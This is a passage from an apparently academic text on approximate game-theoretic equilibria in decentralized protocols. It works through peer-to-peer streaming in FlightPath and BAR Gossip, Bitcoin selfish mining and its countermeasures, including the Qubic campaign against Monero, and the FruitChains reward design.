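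These equivalences hold because the utilities include the harm a party suffers, and because a party that expects harm can walk away. An epsilon bound on a ledger's rewards has neither feature built in. The equivalences also cover only parties that stop early. Asharov and colleagues left open how to extend them to malicious parties that send arbitrary messages. They expected that plain Nash equilibrium would not be enough in that setting, because empty threats would become possible again.

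## FlightPath: a streaming system that tolerates a 10% gain from cheating

Unlike parties to secret sharing, who may want to keep the others ignorant, people watching the same live video rarely mind if others see it too. But in a peer-to-peer stream, the viewers' computers, or peers, pass the video on to one another, and each viewer would save upload bandwidth by receiving without sending. The designers of FlightPath, a peer-to-peer streaming system from 2008, accepted a possible gain of up to 10% from cheating in return for a more reliable picture. Li, Clement and colleagues write in *FlightPath* that earlier researchers had used approximate equilibria only where exact ones were too hard to compute.

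A central source cuts the video into pieces, called updates, and sends each to a few randomly chosen peers. The peers trade updates in pairs, a method called gossip. A server called the tracker keeps the list of members. In the experiments, a round lasted two seconds and an update expired after ten rounds. A round is called "jittered" if a peer doesn't have enough updates by the deadline to play it in full.

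### What exact equilibrium required

Two years earlier, the group had tried to do without a tolerance in *BAR Gossip* (Li, Clement and colleagues, 2006), a streaming protocol for a mixture of Byzantine, altruistic and rational (BAR) peers. Choosing partners at random makes gossip robust, but it also lets a selfish peer pick the most useful partners and pretend that it picked them by chance. BAR Gossip therefore removes the choice by computing each peer's partner from the peer's signature on the round number, and the partner can check the result. Peers must also sign up before the broadcast and stay until it ends.

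Peers in BAR Gossip trade updates one for one, so a peer that has fallen behind has little to offer and may fall further behind. To help it catch up, a second kind of exchange lets it send junk data in place of some updates, though this uses upload bandwidth on data nobody needs. The designers made junk items larger than real updates, by 39% in the prototype, because peers would prefer to send junk if it took less bandwidth.

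Even so, the theorem showed only that compliance is a Nash equilibrium within a single one-for-one exchange, provided that both peers ignore all other exchanges, present or future. For exchanges that allow junk, the group had no proof and instead tested six strategies for a lone peer. Sending as much junk as possible gave slightly less jitter than compliance (0.32% of rounds against 0.48%) but used 317 Kbps of upload bandwidth instead of 300. Equicast, another streaming design of the time, was an exact equilibrium only if losing a single packet hurts a viewer infinitely. FlightPath's equilibrium is only approximate, but it does not need such assumptions, and its bound applies to a peer's behaviour over a long session.

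### How two peers trade

A FlightPath trade has four phases:

1. **Partner selection.** A peer picks a partner by a pseudo-random rule that the partner can verify.
2. **Histories.** Each peer tells the other which updates it has and which it still needs. From the two lists, both compute exactly what each must send. In the basic version, they send equal numbers.
3. **Updates.** Each peer sends its updates in an encrypted "briefcase", followed by a signed "promise" that lists a fingerprint of every item inside.
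4. **Keys.** Once a peer has a briefcase and a matching promise, it sends the key to its own briefcase.

A peer has already uploaded nearly everything it owes by the time it can read anything. It could still withhold the key, but that would save only a few bytes, and it has no reason to want its partner to go without the video. The last message, a serious problem in secret sharing, is therefore almost no problem here.

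The promise guards against peers that send garbage. If a peer's promise truthfully describes a briefcase full of garbage, the peer has signed evidence against itself, because the promise contains a fingerprint that no genuine update has. The tracker permanently expels any peer that has signed such evidence. If the promise instead describes genuine updates, it does not match the briefcase, and the partner refuses to send the key.

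### What the tolerance made possible

Li and colleagues first ran the basic protocol with 517 peers and a 200 Kbps stream, and it performed poorly. A peer took part in two trades per round on average but occasionally in more than eight, which could overwhelm a home connection. The improved version gives peers several choices:

- A peer can choose among a small set of partners and reserve a trade in advance. The partner normally accepts one reservation per round, but it will take on up to four trades if the caller sets a "plead" flag to signal that it has few options left.
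- A peer can ask for updates from the two oldest rounds first, before they expire.
- A peer that is falling behind can start extra trades.
- The numbers of updates that two partners have sent each other can differ by up to 10%. This limit is the imbalance ratio, α.

The source also encodes the 50 updates of each round as 100 blocks, any 50 of which can rebuild the video. A peer that trades with several partners at once splits its needs among them. The coding, the splitting and the reservations reduced peak bandwidth but made jitter worse. The other three changes then cut jitter by several orders of magnitude.

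The imbalance ratio helps most when two peers have traded for a long time. If each has sent the other 500 blocks, one of them can receive 50 more without sending anything back, which is enough for an entire round. An unlucky peer has no such credit when α = 0, while setting α = 1 leaves the system as open to free riders as ordinary gossip. Li and colleagues found 10% a good compromise. This 10% limits the imbalance between two peers and is separate from the tolerance ε, which is also 10%.

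Peers can abuse all of these freedoms. For example, a peer might plead when it has plenty of partners left, to make acceptance more likely. Li and colleagues limit the total gain from all such tricks. They do not try to show that every step is in a peer's interest, as they had for BAR Gossip's one-for-one exchanges.

### Deriving the bound

The utility function is

u = (1 − j)β − wκ,

where β is the benefit of a clean stream, j the average number of jittered rounds per minute, w the upload bandwidth in Kbps and κ the cost of each Kbps. One jittered round per minute is thus enough to make the stream worthless.

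Suppose that a compliant peer has no jitter. Its utility is β − wκ. A cheat can't get a better picture, so it can gain only by uploading less. If it saves a fraction s of the bandwidth, it gains swκ. Dividing by the honest utility gives

ε = swκ / (β − wκ) = s / (c − 1), where c = β / (wκ)

is the ratio of benefit to cost.

The value of s follows from the system's parameters. The source sends each of the 100 blocks to 2.5% of the peers, so a peer gets 2.5 blocks per round from it and needs 47.5 from other peers. Nobody uploads more than 100 blocks in a round, so one trade can give a cheat at most two rounds' worth, or 95 blocks. The imbalance limit requires the cheat to send at least 95/1.1 blocks in return, which rounds up to 87. Sending each block takes 8.832 kilobits, and each trade adds a fixed 2.44 kilobits. The total is about 771 kilobits every four seconds, or 193 Kbps.

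A compliant peer uses about 252 Kbps, so s is 0.236 and ε is at most 0.1 when

c ≥ 1 + 0.236/0.1 = 3.36,

the figure that Li and colleagues report. (They give the honest bandwidth only as approximately 250 Kbps, and exactly 250 would make the threshold 3.29.)

Suppose upload costs a viewer $1 per gigabyte. Following the protocol for an hour then costs about 11.3 cents, and cheating saves at most 2.7 cents, nearly a quarter of that. If the viewer values the hour at 38 cents, following the protocol yields a utility of just under 27 cents, and cheating can raise it by about 10%. The same saving could be a gain of 24% for a viewer who values the hour at twice the upload cost, but only 2.6% for one who values it at ten times the cost.

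Most of this saving comes from the calculation's assumption that a cheat makes only a few large trades and never uploads a superfluous block, rather than from the imbalance ratio. With α = 0 and the same honest bandwidth, s would still be about 0.17 and the threshold 2.66. A real cheat would probably save less, so the bound is cautious in this respect.

However, the proof relies on Li and colleagues' experiments for the value j = 0. If compliant peers had one jittered round every 100 minutes and a cheat could avoid it, the possible gain at c = 3.36 would rise from 10% to about 11.6%. The analysis also leaves out the start and end of a session, on the grounds that they matter little over the length of a film. But expulsion is not much of a threat near the end. A peer that reconsiders at that point, as in the stricter test of Mailath and colleagues, may have more to gain from cheating than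 the average over the session.

### Measurements with hundreds of peers

Li and colleagues streamed an hour of video to 517 peers three times. About 98% of the peers received every packet. In the worst run, one peer missed six seconds of video, five missed four seconds and three missed two, all during the first minute. FlightPath also let peers join and leave during a stream, which BAR Gossip did not. When 400 newcomers joined a session of 50 at once, none of the original peers had any jitter. The stream survived the sudden departure of 70% of the peers, but not of 75%.

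In a test with 443 peers, some behaved normally for 100 rounds and then turned malicious. They started as many trades as they could, accepted every reservation and claimed to need all but the newest updates, so that their partners would set aside a lot of bandwidth for them, but then sent nothing. With 10% of the peers malicious, none of the others suffered jitter. At 12%, 14% and 16%, some did, although the chart of the results only goes up to 5% of peers per round. The compliant peers also uploaded more to make up for wasted trades. That would loosen the equilibrium bound, because complying takes more upload while a cheat's minimum upload stays the same.

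The equilibrium proof does not apply to these attackers because they do not care about their own utility, so the evidence that FlightPath withstands them depends on which attacks were tested. Li and colleagues tested several and reported the most harmful. *OSDI '08*, a review on the blog The Paper Trail, calls it surprising that there is no standard model of worst-case malicious behaviour to apply to new protocols.

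Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2008) illustrate the danger in *The Lotus-Eater Attack*, which simulates an attacker on BAR Gossip who gives updates away and does nothing that would get a peer expelled. The attacker tries to supply 70% of the peers with as many updates as possible, so that they have little left to trade for and the other peers can't find enough partners. The attacker must control 22% of the system to make the stream unreliable for those other peers, or as little as 4% if it can deliver updates outside the scheduled trades. An attacker whose machines do nothing would need 42%.

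FlightPath's peers have more choice of partners, so these percentages don't carry over. But they too stop asking for blocks once they have enough, and a test in which attackers send nothing can't show how they would respond to gifts. Kash and colleagues also found that the attacker needed almost 50% more machines when peers were willing to give one update more than they received, and slightly more to peers that had fallen behind. An approximate equilibrium can allow this generosity, which an exact one might rule out.

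### If anyone can download the cheat

Even if the bound is right, peers will comply only if they ignore gains of up to 10%. Li and colleagues assume that the effort of switching programs and the risk that a new one is faulty or malicious will deter them. The Paper Trail calls this plausible because people seem to act only when the return clearly exceeds the effort. But nobody measured how large a gain would make peers switch, and a shared cheating program removes most of the effort.

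The FlightPath paper mentions such a program. KaZaA was a file-sharing network that gave better service to users who contributed more, and KaZaA Lite was a modified version of its software that reported false contributions. By mid-2005 it was almost as widely used as the original. But cheating was only part of its appeal. The newspaper article *KaZaA users brace for hijack* describes it as a version without the hidden software that came with the official program, so its popularity doesn't show how many people would switch for a 10% gain alone. It does suggest that fear of malicious software may not keep users on the official program, since here the official program was the one with hidden software. Users may also switch for a gain below the threshold if the cheat comes with something else they want.

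BitTorrent, another file-sharing system, is a clearer example. In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues present BitTyrant, a client they released that works out how little it can upload to each partner and still get data in return. In 114 real downloads, it was faster than a standard client by a median factor of 1.72. This gain is far above 10%, so it doesn't test FlightPath's threshold, but anyone could install the software that produced it. In tests where every peer used BitTyrant, downloads became faster overall as long as fast peers still contributed their spare capacity. When fast peers held that capacity back, a slow peer's average download time rose from 314 to 733 seconds.

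In their BAR Gossip paper, Li and colleagues argued that peers would not organise a rival exchange of updates, because they would have to install a second program and trust it to deliver the stream without the broadcaster's support. A modified FlightPath client avoids both problems, since it replaces the original program and uses the same source and messages. At the prices above, it would save a viewer up to $2.70 over 100 hours. That is not much, but the client only has to be installed once, which may take only a minute. The system's best protection may be viewers who pay a flat rate and have bandwidth to spare, since they would gain practically nothing from the modified client.

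Expulsion would not stop such a client, because it works only against peers that sign provably false messages. A client can plead too early or always use its full 10% credit without signing any. Expulsion also requires each peer to have one permanent identity, as Li and colleagues assume. Otherwise a peer caught sending garbage could rejoin under another name.

If every peer ran the ideal cheating program, the stream would fail. Each would upload 87 blocks every two rounds, or 43.5 per round. Peers can't receive more from one another than they send, so each would get an average of 43.5 blocks from other peers and 2.5 from the source. That total of 46 is four short of the 50 needed to rebuild a round. When few peers cheat, compliant peers can supply the four missing blocks per cheat. If half the peers cheated, each of the others would have to upload about 18 Kbps more, which would make cheating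 more attractive to them. The 10% bound applies only to a lone cheat.

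## Bitcoin mining: when withholding blocks pays

A Bitcoin miner who withholds blocks gains by making other miners' work worthless. Unlike a cheating FlightPath viewer, who gains by uploading less, the miner saves nothing, because the machines run at full power whatever the miner does with the results.

### Mining and the longest chain

Bitcoin is a ledger of payments that no bank or other central body maintains. Computers called miners add payments in batches, called blocks, by solving a puzzle. The puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any data into a number that looks random. A miner must find a value that, combined with the new payments and the hash of the previous block, hashes to a number below a set limit. The only known method is trial and error, so a miner's chance of finding the next block is proportional to its computing power. Anyone can check a solution immediately. This system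 is called proof of work. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the protocol resets the difficulty of the puzzle so that a new block appears every ten minutes on average.

Each block refers to the one before it, so the blocks form a chain. If two miners find a block at almost the same time, the chain forks, which happened about once every 60 blocks in Bitcoin's early years. The honest strategy is to publish every block immediately and to extend the longest chain, or the branch that arrived first if two are equally long. Eventually one branch pulls ahead and everybody abandons the other. Each block on the surviving chain earns its miner a reward of new coins and payment fees. The abandoned blocks, called orphans, earn nothing.

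If all miners follow the protocol and accidental forks are rare, a miner with 35% of the computing power earns about 35% of the rewards. Many miners join pools, which share rewards to give their members a steadier income. A pool with one coordinator counts as a single miner here.

### Keeping a block secret

In *Majority is not Enough* (2013), Eyal and Sirer described a deviation called selfish mining. A miner with a fraction α of the power keeps new blocks secret and releases them when doing so will orphan the blocks of others. Everybody else is honest. If the selfish miner publishes a block to compete with an honest one of the same height, a fraction γ of the honest power works on the selfish miner's block. The strategy depends only on how many blocks the secret branch is ahead:

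- **No lead (state 0).** Everybody works on the same chain. If the selfish miner finds the next block, it keeps the block secret and leads by one.
- **Lead of one (state 1).** If the selfish miner finds another block, it leads by two. If an honest miner finds one, the selfish miner publishes its own at once, which creates a tie.
- **Tie (state 0′).** If the selfish miner finds the next block, with probability α, it earns both blocks on its branch. With probability γ(1 − α), an honest miner extends the selfish miner's block, and each side earns one. With probability (1 − γ)(1 − α), an honest miner extends the honest block, and the selfish miner loses its block.
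- **Lead of two (state 2).** If an honest miner finds a block, the selfish miner publishes its whole branch. This is now one block longer than the honest branch, so everybody switches to it.
- **Lead of three or more.** Each honest find reduces the lead by one, and the selfish miner publishes its oldest secret block. The honest block will end up an orphan, because the selfish miner still leads by at least two.

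The selfish miner risks losing a block only when it leads by exactly one. By working out how often the system is in each state, Eyal and Sirer obtained the selfish miner's long-run share of the blocks on the chain:

R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)].

A miner with 35% of the mining power that loses every tie unless it finds the next block itself has α = 0.35 and γ = 0. Withholding blocks earns it 0.16415/0.447875 = 36.65% of the rewards, compared with 35% for honest mining. The honest profile is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium only if ε is at least 0.0165 in share of the rewards, or 4.7% of the miner's honest revenue.

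Both sides lose blocks. Of every 1,000 blocks, the selfish miner finds 350 and the others find 650. The selfish miner enters about 115 ties and loses 74 of them, so it keeps 276 blocks on the chain. The others lose 174 blocks and keep 476. Because the selfish miner loses 21% of its blocks and the others lose 27%, its share of the chain rises from 35% to about 37%, even though it has fewer blocks there than honest mining would have given it.

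At exactly one third of the power and γ = 0, the formula gives a share of one third, so this strategy gains nothing. A miner with 30% would end up with only 27.3%. In general, selfish mining raises the share if

α > (1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ).

This threshold is one third if no honest miners build on the selfish miner's block in a tie, one quarter if half of them do, and zero if all of them do. At γ = 1/2, the miner with 35% of the power earns 41.6% of the revenue, so the necessary ε rises to 0.066, or 19% of what that miner would earn by mining honestly.

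Eyal and Sirer thought that γ could be close to 1 in practice, because a selfish miner can connect many cheap non-mining computers to the network to pass on its own blocks quickly and ignore competing ones. They proposed that honest miners choose at random between branches of equal length, which fixes γ at 1/2.

They also warned that a successful selfish pool would attract members until it had a majority. In the example with 35% of the power and γ = 0, a small miner would earn about 7% more per unit of computing power by joining the pool than by staying honest. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2018), in *On profitability of selfish mining*, agree that the incentive exists, but they doubt that the pool would keep growing, because if all the miners knew about the strategy, they would probably take countermeasures.

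### The best way to withhold

A profitable deviation gives only a lower bound on epsilon, because another deviation may be more profitable. *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar, 2015) searches for the most profitable one by letting the deviator choose an action after every block. It can give up its branch, publish enough blocks to overtake the public chain, publish a block that ties with the latest honest one, or wait.

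The deviator wants to maximise its share of the chain, which is a ratio, but standard methods maximise sums. Sapirshtein and colleagues therefore guess a value ρ for the best possible share. They give the deviator 1 − ρ points for each of its blocks on the chain and subtract ρ points for each block of the others. The guess was too low if the best strategy's average score is positive, and too high if it is negative. They repeatedly halve the range of possible values until ρ is as close to the best share as desired.

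The best strategies differ from Eyal and Sirer's mainly because the deviator sometimes keeps mining on its secret branch after falling behind. With about a third of the power and γ = 0, a deviator with one secret block gives up only when the public branch reaches three blocks. With four secret blocks, it gives up when the public branch reaches seven. This raises the share of a miner with exactly one third of the power to 33.7%, about 1% more than it would earn by mining honestly, while Eyal and Sirer's strategy gains it nothing. The improvement over their strategy is also small for larger miners. At 47.5% of the power, the share rises from 78.3% to 80.2%.

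Random tie-breaking has a drawback, which is that a deviator who has fallen behind can catch up and still get half the honest mining power to mine on its block, even if that block comes late. The best strategy under this rule is profitable above 23.2% of the mining power, rather than the 25% that Eyal and Sirer calculated.

These calculations assume that blocks reach everybody instantly. Sapirshtein and colleagues also showed that with any network delay, miners of every size can profit by deviating. The deviator mines honestly until an accidental fork has left it with k − 1 blocks against k on the other branch. It would lose its k − 1 blocks by giving up, while its chance of catching up does not depend on k, so for large enough k it should keep mining on its own branch a little longer. Forks of that length are extremely rare, so the average gain may well be tiny for a small miner. With network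 delay, honest mining is therefore not an exact equilibrium, whatever the miners' sizes, but it could still be an approximate one with a small epsilon.

### Why analyses disagree

Several researchers have proved that honest mining is a Nash equilibrium, and others have proved that it is not. *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs* traces the contradiction to differences in the game and the utility function. If the puzzle's difficulty never changes and miners care about absolute rewards, honest mining is an approximate equilibrium even against a coalition of all miners but one. It is no longer an approximate equilibrium if miners care about relative rewards instead.

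The first result holds because a miner's computing power determines how many blocks it finds per hour, and honest mining earns a reward for each one. Withholding blocks can only cause some of those rewards to be lost. In the example above, selfish mining earns 276 rewards in the time honest mining would have earned 350. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco proved that no strategy earns more per unit of time than honest mining as long as the difficulty stays the same.

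But Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty. Orphans do not count towards the 2,016 blocks, so selfish mining makes the network look weaker than it is, and the protocol makes the puzzle easier. Blocks then come at the normal rate again, and the selfish miner receives 36.65% of the normal rewards. From then on, a higher share of blocks also means a higher income. *Three variations of Heads or Tails Game for Bitcoin* (2024) likewise treats profit per unit of time as the only economically sensible measure, and finds it equivalent to the share of blocks only in the long run, after difficulty adjustments.

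The wait for a profit can be long. Let q be the deviator's share of the power, q′ its share of the blocks and δ the factor by which withholding lengthens the first 2,016-block period. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's formula for the expected time to break even, if the attack begins just after an adjustment, is

q′(δ − 1) / (q′ − q) × 14 days.

For the miner with 35% of the power, δ is 1.33 and the result is about 103 days. The first period takes 18.6 days instead of 14, and the miner ends it about 200 blocks behind what honest mining would have earned. It then gains 33 blocks every two weeks, so it needs another 12 weeks to catch up. Over a full year it earns 3.4% more than it would by mining honestly, compared with 4.7% more in the long-run calculation. The wait can be similar for smaller but well-connected miners. In an example from *Profit lag and alternate network mining* (2020), withholding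 blocks becomes profitable after about ten weeks.

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco propose counting orphans when setting the difficulty. The selfish miner in the example creates about 666 orphans for every 2,016 blocks on the chain. If the formula included these, the difficulty would stay the same, because the network's power has not changed. Selfish mining would then never increase a miner's income. It would still raise this miner's share to 36.65%, so a miner who wanted to outgrow its competitors might accept the lower income.

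Results also depend on what a deviating miner may do and what the other miners see. Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues studied two simplified games in *Blockchain Mining Games* (2016), in which a miner's utility is its share of the rewards. In one, miners must publish every block immediately but can choose which earlier block to extend. Honest mining is an equilibrium in this game if no miner has more than 36.1% of the mining power, but not if a miner has 45.5% or more. They computed the threshold to be about 41.8%.

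In the other game, miners can withhold a block but must announce that they have found it. Kiayias and colleagues proved that honest mining is an equilibrium of this game if every miner has at most 30.8% of the power. The critical choice is whether to publish or withhold when one block ahead. For a miner with a fraction p of the power, publishing is worth 1 − p block rewards, after subtracting the miner's average earnings for each block added to the chain. Withholding is worth at most p(2 − 4p + p²)/(1 − 2p) on the same measure. At p = 0.25, publishing is better because it is worth 0.75 and withholding is worth at most 0.53. The two expressions are equal at p ≈ 0.308.

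This figure is proven to be safe, but the true threshold is probably slightly higher. *Blockchain Mining Games with Pay Forward* (2019) uses computations to estimate it at about 0.33, or about 0.38 if miners pass part of their reward to whoever mines the next block. The compulsory announcement probably makes little difference, because honest miners ignore it.

With γ = 0 wherever ties matter, the results compare as follows.

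| What a miner values | What a deviator may do | Largest miner for which honest mining is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per hour, fixed difficulty | withhold blocks in secret | any size |
| Share of blocks | choose which block to extend, but publish at once | about 0.418 (proven: 0.361) |
| Share of blocks | withhold blocks in secret | about 0.33 |
| Share of blocks | withhold blocks, but announce each find | at least 0.308 |
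| Share of blocks, with network delays | withhold blocks in secret | none |

### Inertial mining

Selfish mining works because honest miners switch as soon as they see a longer branch. Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz (2026), in *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining*, propose that they should be slower to switch. Under their strategy, inertial mining, miners publish every block at once and extend the chain as long as there is only one. They behave differently from ordinary honest miners only after a fork:

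1. If several branches continue from the block they were working on, they all choose the same branch by a public random draw, whose result nobody knows in advance.
2. They then stay on that branch, even if it is shorter, until some branch is at least I blocks longer than every other.

Suppose a selfish miner has two secret blocks when the others find one. In Bitcoin, it can publish both and is sure to win. Against inertial miners, the draw gives its branch only an even chance, even though that branch is one block longer. If the selfish miner waits longer, the others start mining on their own block, and it then needs a lead of I blocks.

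Mueller-Frank and colleagues proved that inertial mining is an exact Nash equilibrium when I is large enough and every miner has less than half the mining power. A miner's utility is again its long-run share of blocks, which in equilibrium equals its share of the mining power. Miners could adopt the strategy without changing Bitcoin's rules for valid blocks.

The proof has to rule out every deviation, including those that build complicated trees of secret blocks. A deviator with power α gets a share above α only if (1 − α) times the number of its own blocks on the chain exceeds α times the number of everyone else's. The proof therefore credits the deviator with 1 − α for each of its blocks that survives and α for each honest block it displaces. This is the scoring rule of Sapirshtein and colleagues with ρ set to α. The proof assigns every displaced honest block to one of the deviator's blocks,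 so that nothing is counted twice.

An honestly mined block survives and displaces nothing, so it scores 1 − α. Now consider a block that the deviator withholds or attaches somewhere else. With probability α the deviator also finds the next block, in which case the first may survive unopposed and score 1 − α. Otherwise it has to win a random draw against an honest block. It does so at most half the time, and then scores at most 1, for surviving and displacing one block. Leaving aside some rare events, the average score is at most

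α(1 − α) + (1 − α)/2 = (1 − α)(α + 1/2),

which is less than 1 − α whenever α is below one half. At α = 0.35, the bound is 0.5525, compared with 0.65 for an honest block.

The difference of 0.0975 must offset the rare events in which the deviator builds a long lead and displaces many blocks at once. The chance of ever getting k blocks ahead from a level start is (α/(1 − α))ᵏ. For six blocks, this is 2.4% at α = 0.35 but 30% at α = 0.45, where the difference is also smaller, at 0.0275. The value of I must therefore increase as the largest miner approaches half the power. Mueller-Frank and colleagues do not calculate the required value, but they expect it to be practical unless a miner is extremely close to half the power.

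No strategy of this kind can work once a miner has more than half the mining power. Such a miner can ignore everyone else's blocks and extend only its own, and its chain will eventually be the longest. Since it can guarantee itself all the rewards in the long run, it must receive them all in every equilibrium. The same applies to a coalition of smaller miners with a combined majority. For a coalition with less than half the power, the accounting argument should still hold if I is large enough for its combined power, because the proof already treats all the honest miners as one.

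Besides inertial mining, another equilibrium below one half is for every miner to extend only its own blocks, since no miner gains by deviating alone. The largest miner then ends up with the entire chain. Mueller-Frank and colleagues consider this outcome unrealistic because the other miners would have no reason to stay.

### After a network split

Inertial mining makes accidental forks last longer. Suppose a network failure separates the miners into two halves of equal power, and the branches are equally long when the connection returns. Under Bitcoin's rule, the next block usually ends the fork. Under inertial mining, each half stays on its own branch until one branch leads by I blocks. If I = 6, this takes 36 blocks on average, or six hours, and the losing side wastes about 15 blocks after the connection returns. If I = 20, it takes 400 blocks, or almost three days. Until the fork ends,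 there are two versions of the ledger, and a payment on one of them may disappear.

Mueller-Frank and colleagues' model has no such failures. Exactly one miner finds a block in each period, and everybody sees published blocks immediately. The researchers believe, but have not proved, that a similar result would hold with outages. They also suggest breaking ties at random when a fork is only one block long, as most are, but have not proved that extension either.

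The theorem also does not establish that miners would have reason to keep complying after a fork. Forks never occur when all miners comply, so the rule for staying on a branch works as a threat, which may not be credible. Suppose a deviator's branch is I − 1 blocks ahead. An inertial miner is supposed to keep working on the shorter branch, but if it added one block to the longer branch, everybody would switch and its reward would be certain. The paper does not claim that its equilibrium is subgame perfect.

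The utility function does not capture this temptation, because gaining or losing any finite number of blocks does not change a miner's long-run share. This measure may suit a company that expects to mine for decades, but a miner with electricity bills due this month could care about those blocks. The same objection applied to averages over time in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Selfish mining in practice

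Eyal and Sirer noted in 2013 that some Bitcoin pools already had more than 25% of the mining power, and at times more than a third. Yet Mueller-Frank and colleagues report that observers have seen little selfish mining on Bitcoin in more than sixteen years. Pool operators may be deterred by the initial loss of revenue, and they may also fear that an attack would lower the value of their coins and equipment. There is more evidence of selfish mining on smaller blockchains. Mueller-Frank and colleagues cite a 2024 statistical study by Li, Campajola and Tessone, which found patterns consistent with it on several of them, most strongly on Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash.

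The best-documented case is an open campaign against Monero, a currency designed for private payments. In August 2025, another blockchain network, Qubic, directed its miners to Monero and announced a "51% takeover". Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, identified Qubic's blocks from network records, data collected by Monero users and keys that Qubic later disclosed. Qubic's share of the blocks found averaged 23.4%. It passed 50% in some hours but never reached 51% over a whole day. Orphans became more common, and miners had to abandon longer branches than usual.

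Lee and Kim found ten periods of sustained withholding, during which Qubic averaged 28.3% of the mining power. Its blocks usually reached other miners late, so γ was close to zero. Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts a share of 24.6%, and Qubic's actual share was 25.8%, less than honest mining would have brought. Qubic did not follow the formula's strategy consistently. It sometimes published blocks earlier than the strategy prescribes, and at eleven heights it mined two blocks on the same parent, which wasted work.

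Monero adjusts its difficulty continuously, so the withholding made mining easier in the intervals that followed. Lee and Kim estimate that this brought Qubic about 462 extra blocks. But over the ten periods and the intervals after them, Qubic earned 11,045 blocks, 4% fewer than the roughly 11,505 expected from honest mining.

The campaign is therefore consistent with the theory about revenue, but not with the assumption that miners deviate only to increase it. A miner of Qubic's size that loses most ties cannot earn more block rewards through selfish mining, but Qubic attacked anyway. It used its Monero earnings to buy back its own token and advertised the campaign heavily, so it may have hoped for a payoff outside mining, through publicity or a higher token price. However, between 1 August and 17 October, Qubic's token lost 43% of its value, while Monero's coin lost 1%.

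## FruitChains: from fair rewards to an approximate equilibrium

In Bitcoin, a miner whose block is orphaned loses the whole reward, and selfish mining exploits this. In *FruitChains*, Pass and Shi (2017) proposed a proof-of-work ledger that pays miners for something other than blocks, so that losing a block costs little. They proved that every honest group of miners receives close to its fair share of the rewards, and concluded that no coalition with less than half the computing power can gain much by deviating.

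### Blocks and fruits

Miners in FruitChains look for two things at once. Blocks form the chain, as in Bitcoin. Fruits are much easier to find, and they contain the payments and earn the rewards. Stouka and Zacharias (2023), in *On the (De)centralization of FruitChains*, describe the procedure in detail:

1. The miner assembles a puzzle from the hash of the latest block, the hash of an earlier block from which the new fruit will "hang", a fingerprint of the fruits still waiting for a place on the chain, the new payments and a random number.
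2. It hashes all of this together. If the last part of the result is below a certain limit, the miner has found a fruit. If the first part is below a much stricter limit, it has found a block.
3. It sends any fruit or block to everybody at once, and then tries another random number.

A miner cannot know in advance what a hash will produce, so it cannot put its power into blocks alone or fruits alone.

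An honest miner who finds a block puts into it all the valid recent fruits not yet on the chain, including those of other miners. If a selfish miner orphans an honest block that holds 1,000 fruits, the next honest block can record the same fruits. The selfish miner may leave them out of its own blocks, but that only delays them, provided that an honest block reaches the chain while they are still recent.

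Pass's lecture slides, *Permisionless Consensus*, give a worst case for a chain like Bitcoin's. If an attacker has a fraction ρ of the power and also controls the network, at least 1 − ρ/(1 − ρ) of the blocks on the chain are still honest. That is half when ρ is one third, a third when ρ is 40%, and about 4% when ρ is 49%. An attacker with a third of the power can therefore take half of Bitcoin's rewards. In FruitChains, the same attacker still leaves honest miners about 50 opportunities to record their fruits in every 100 blocks.

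A fruit counts only if the block it hangs from is among the last r·k blocks, where k is the security parameter and r is a constant the designer chooses. Without this expiry rule, an attacker could hoard fruits for a year and then swamp part of the chain with them. Honest miners hang their fruits from a block k places back, which is deep enough to almost certainly stay on the chain.

The protocol shares rewards and transaction fees evenly among the miners of the fruits in a long segment of the chain. A miner's income depends on how many of those fruits it mined, so it gains little by competing for a single fruit with an unusually large fee.

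### From fairness to a bound on gains

Pass and Shi prove a fairness theorem: if the attackers have less than half the power, an honest group with a fraction φ of the power gets at least (1 − δ)φ of the rewards in any sufficiently long segment, except with negligible probability. The designer chooses the tolerance δ, which is a small number. With δ = 1%, a group with 20% of the power can count on at least 19.8% of the rewards.

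The theorem concerns what honest miners receive, but it also limits what a coalition can take from them:

1. A coalition with a fraction φ of the power, less than half, deviates in any way it likes. Everybody else complies.
2. The others are an honest group with 1 − φ of the power, so they get at least (1 − δ)(1 − φ) of the rewards.
3. The coalition gets what is left, which is at most 1 − (1 − δ)(1 − φ) = φ + δ(1 − φ).
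4. If the coalition had complied, it would have been an honest group itself and would have received at least (1 − δ)φ.
5. Subtracting the last amount from the one before leaves exactly δ.

Therefore, no coalition with less than half of the computing power can gain more than a fraction δ of the total payout. This argument holds whatever strategy the coalition uses, whereas Sapirshtein and colleagues had to search for the best way to attack Bitcoin.

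Pass and Shi state that no coalition with less than half the power can gain more than a factor of 1 + 3δ by deviating, so honest mining is a 3δ-Nash equilibrium even against such coalitions. If the gain is measured against what the same coalition would earn by complying, which is the natural comparison, the fairness inequality is enough to prove this bound for large coalitions but not for small ones. The case of δ = 1%, where the stated factor is 1.03, shows this.

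| Coalition's share of the power | Least the others can get | Most the coalition can get | Multiple of its fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.01% | 1.99% | 1.99 |
| 40% | 59.4% | 40.6% | 1.015 |

The inequality would allow the coalition with 1% of the power to almost double its income, because 1% of the others' rewards is nearly as much as the coalition would normally earn. In general, it allows income to increase by a factor of 1 + δ(1 − φ)/φ, which is at most 1 + 3δ only if the coalition has at least a quarter of the power. Measured against the guaranteed minimum of (1 − δ)φ instead of the fair share φ, the increase stays within that limit only if the coalition has slightly more than a third.

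The factor of 1 + 3δ for coalitions of every size therefore also requires a limit on how many fruits the coalition can produce. The design provides one, because fruits take computing power to find and they expire. Suppose all miners together find a million fruits while a segment fills up, and the small coalition finds 10,000 of them. To reach 1.99% of a million, it would need 19,900. If it kept 1% of the others' fruits off the chain, it would have 10,000 out of 990,100, or 1.01%. If it also added 100 fruits saved from earlier, it would have 1.02%. It would then earn about 2% more than its fair share, because the rewards the others lose are split among everyone who still has fruits in the segment, and most of those fruits belong to the others.

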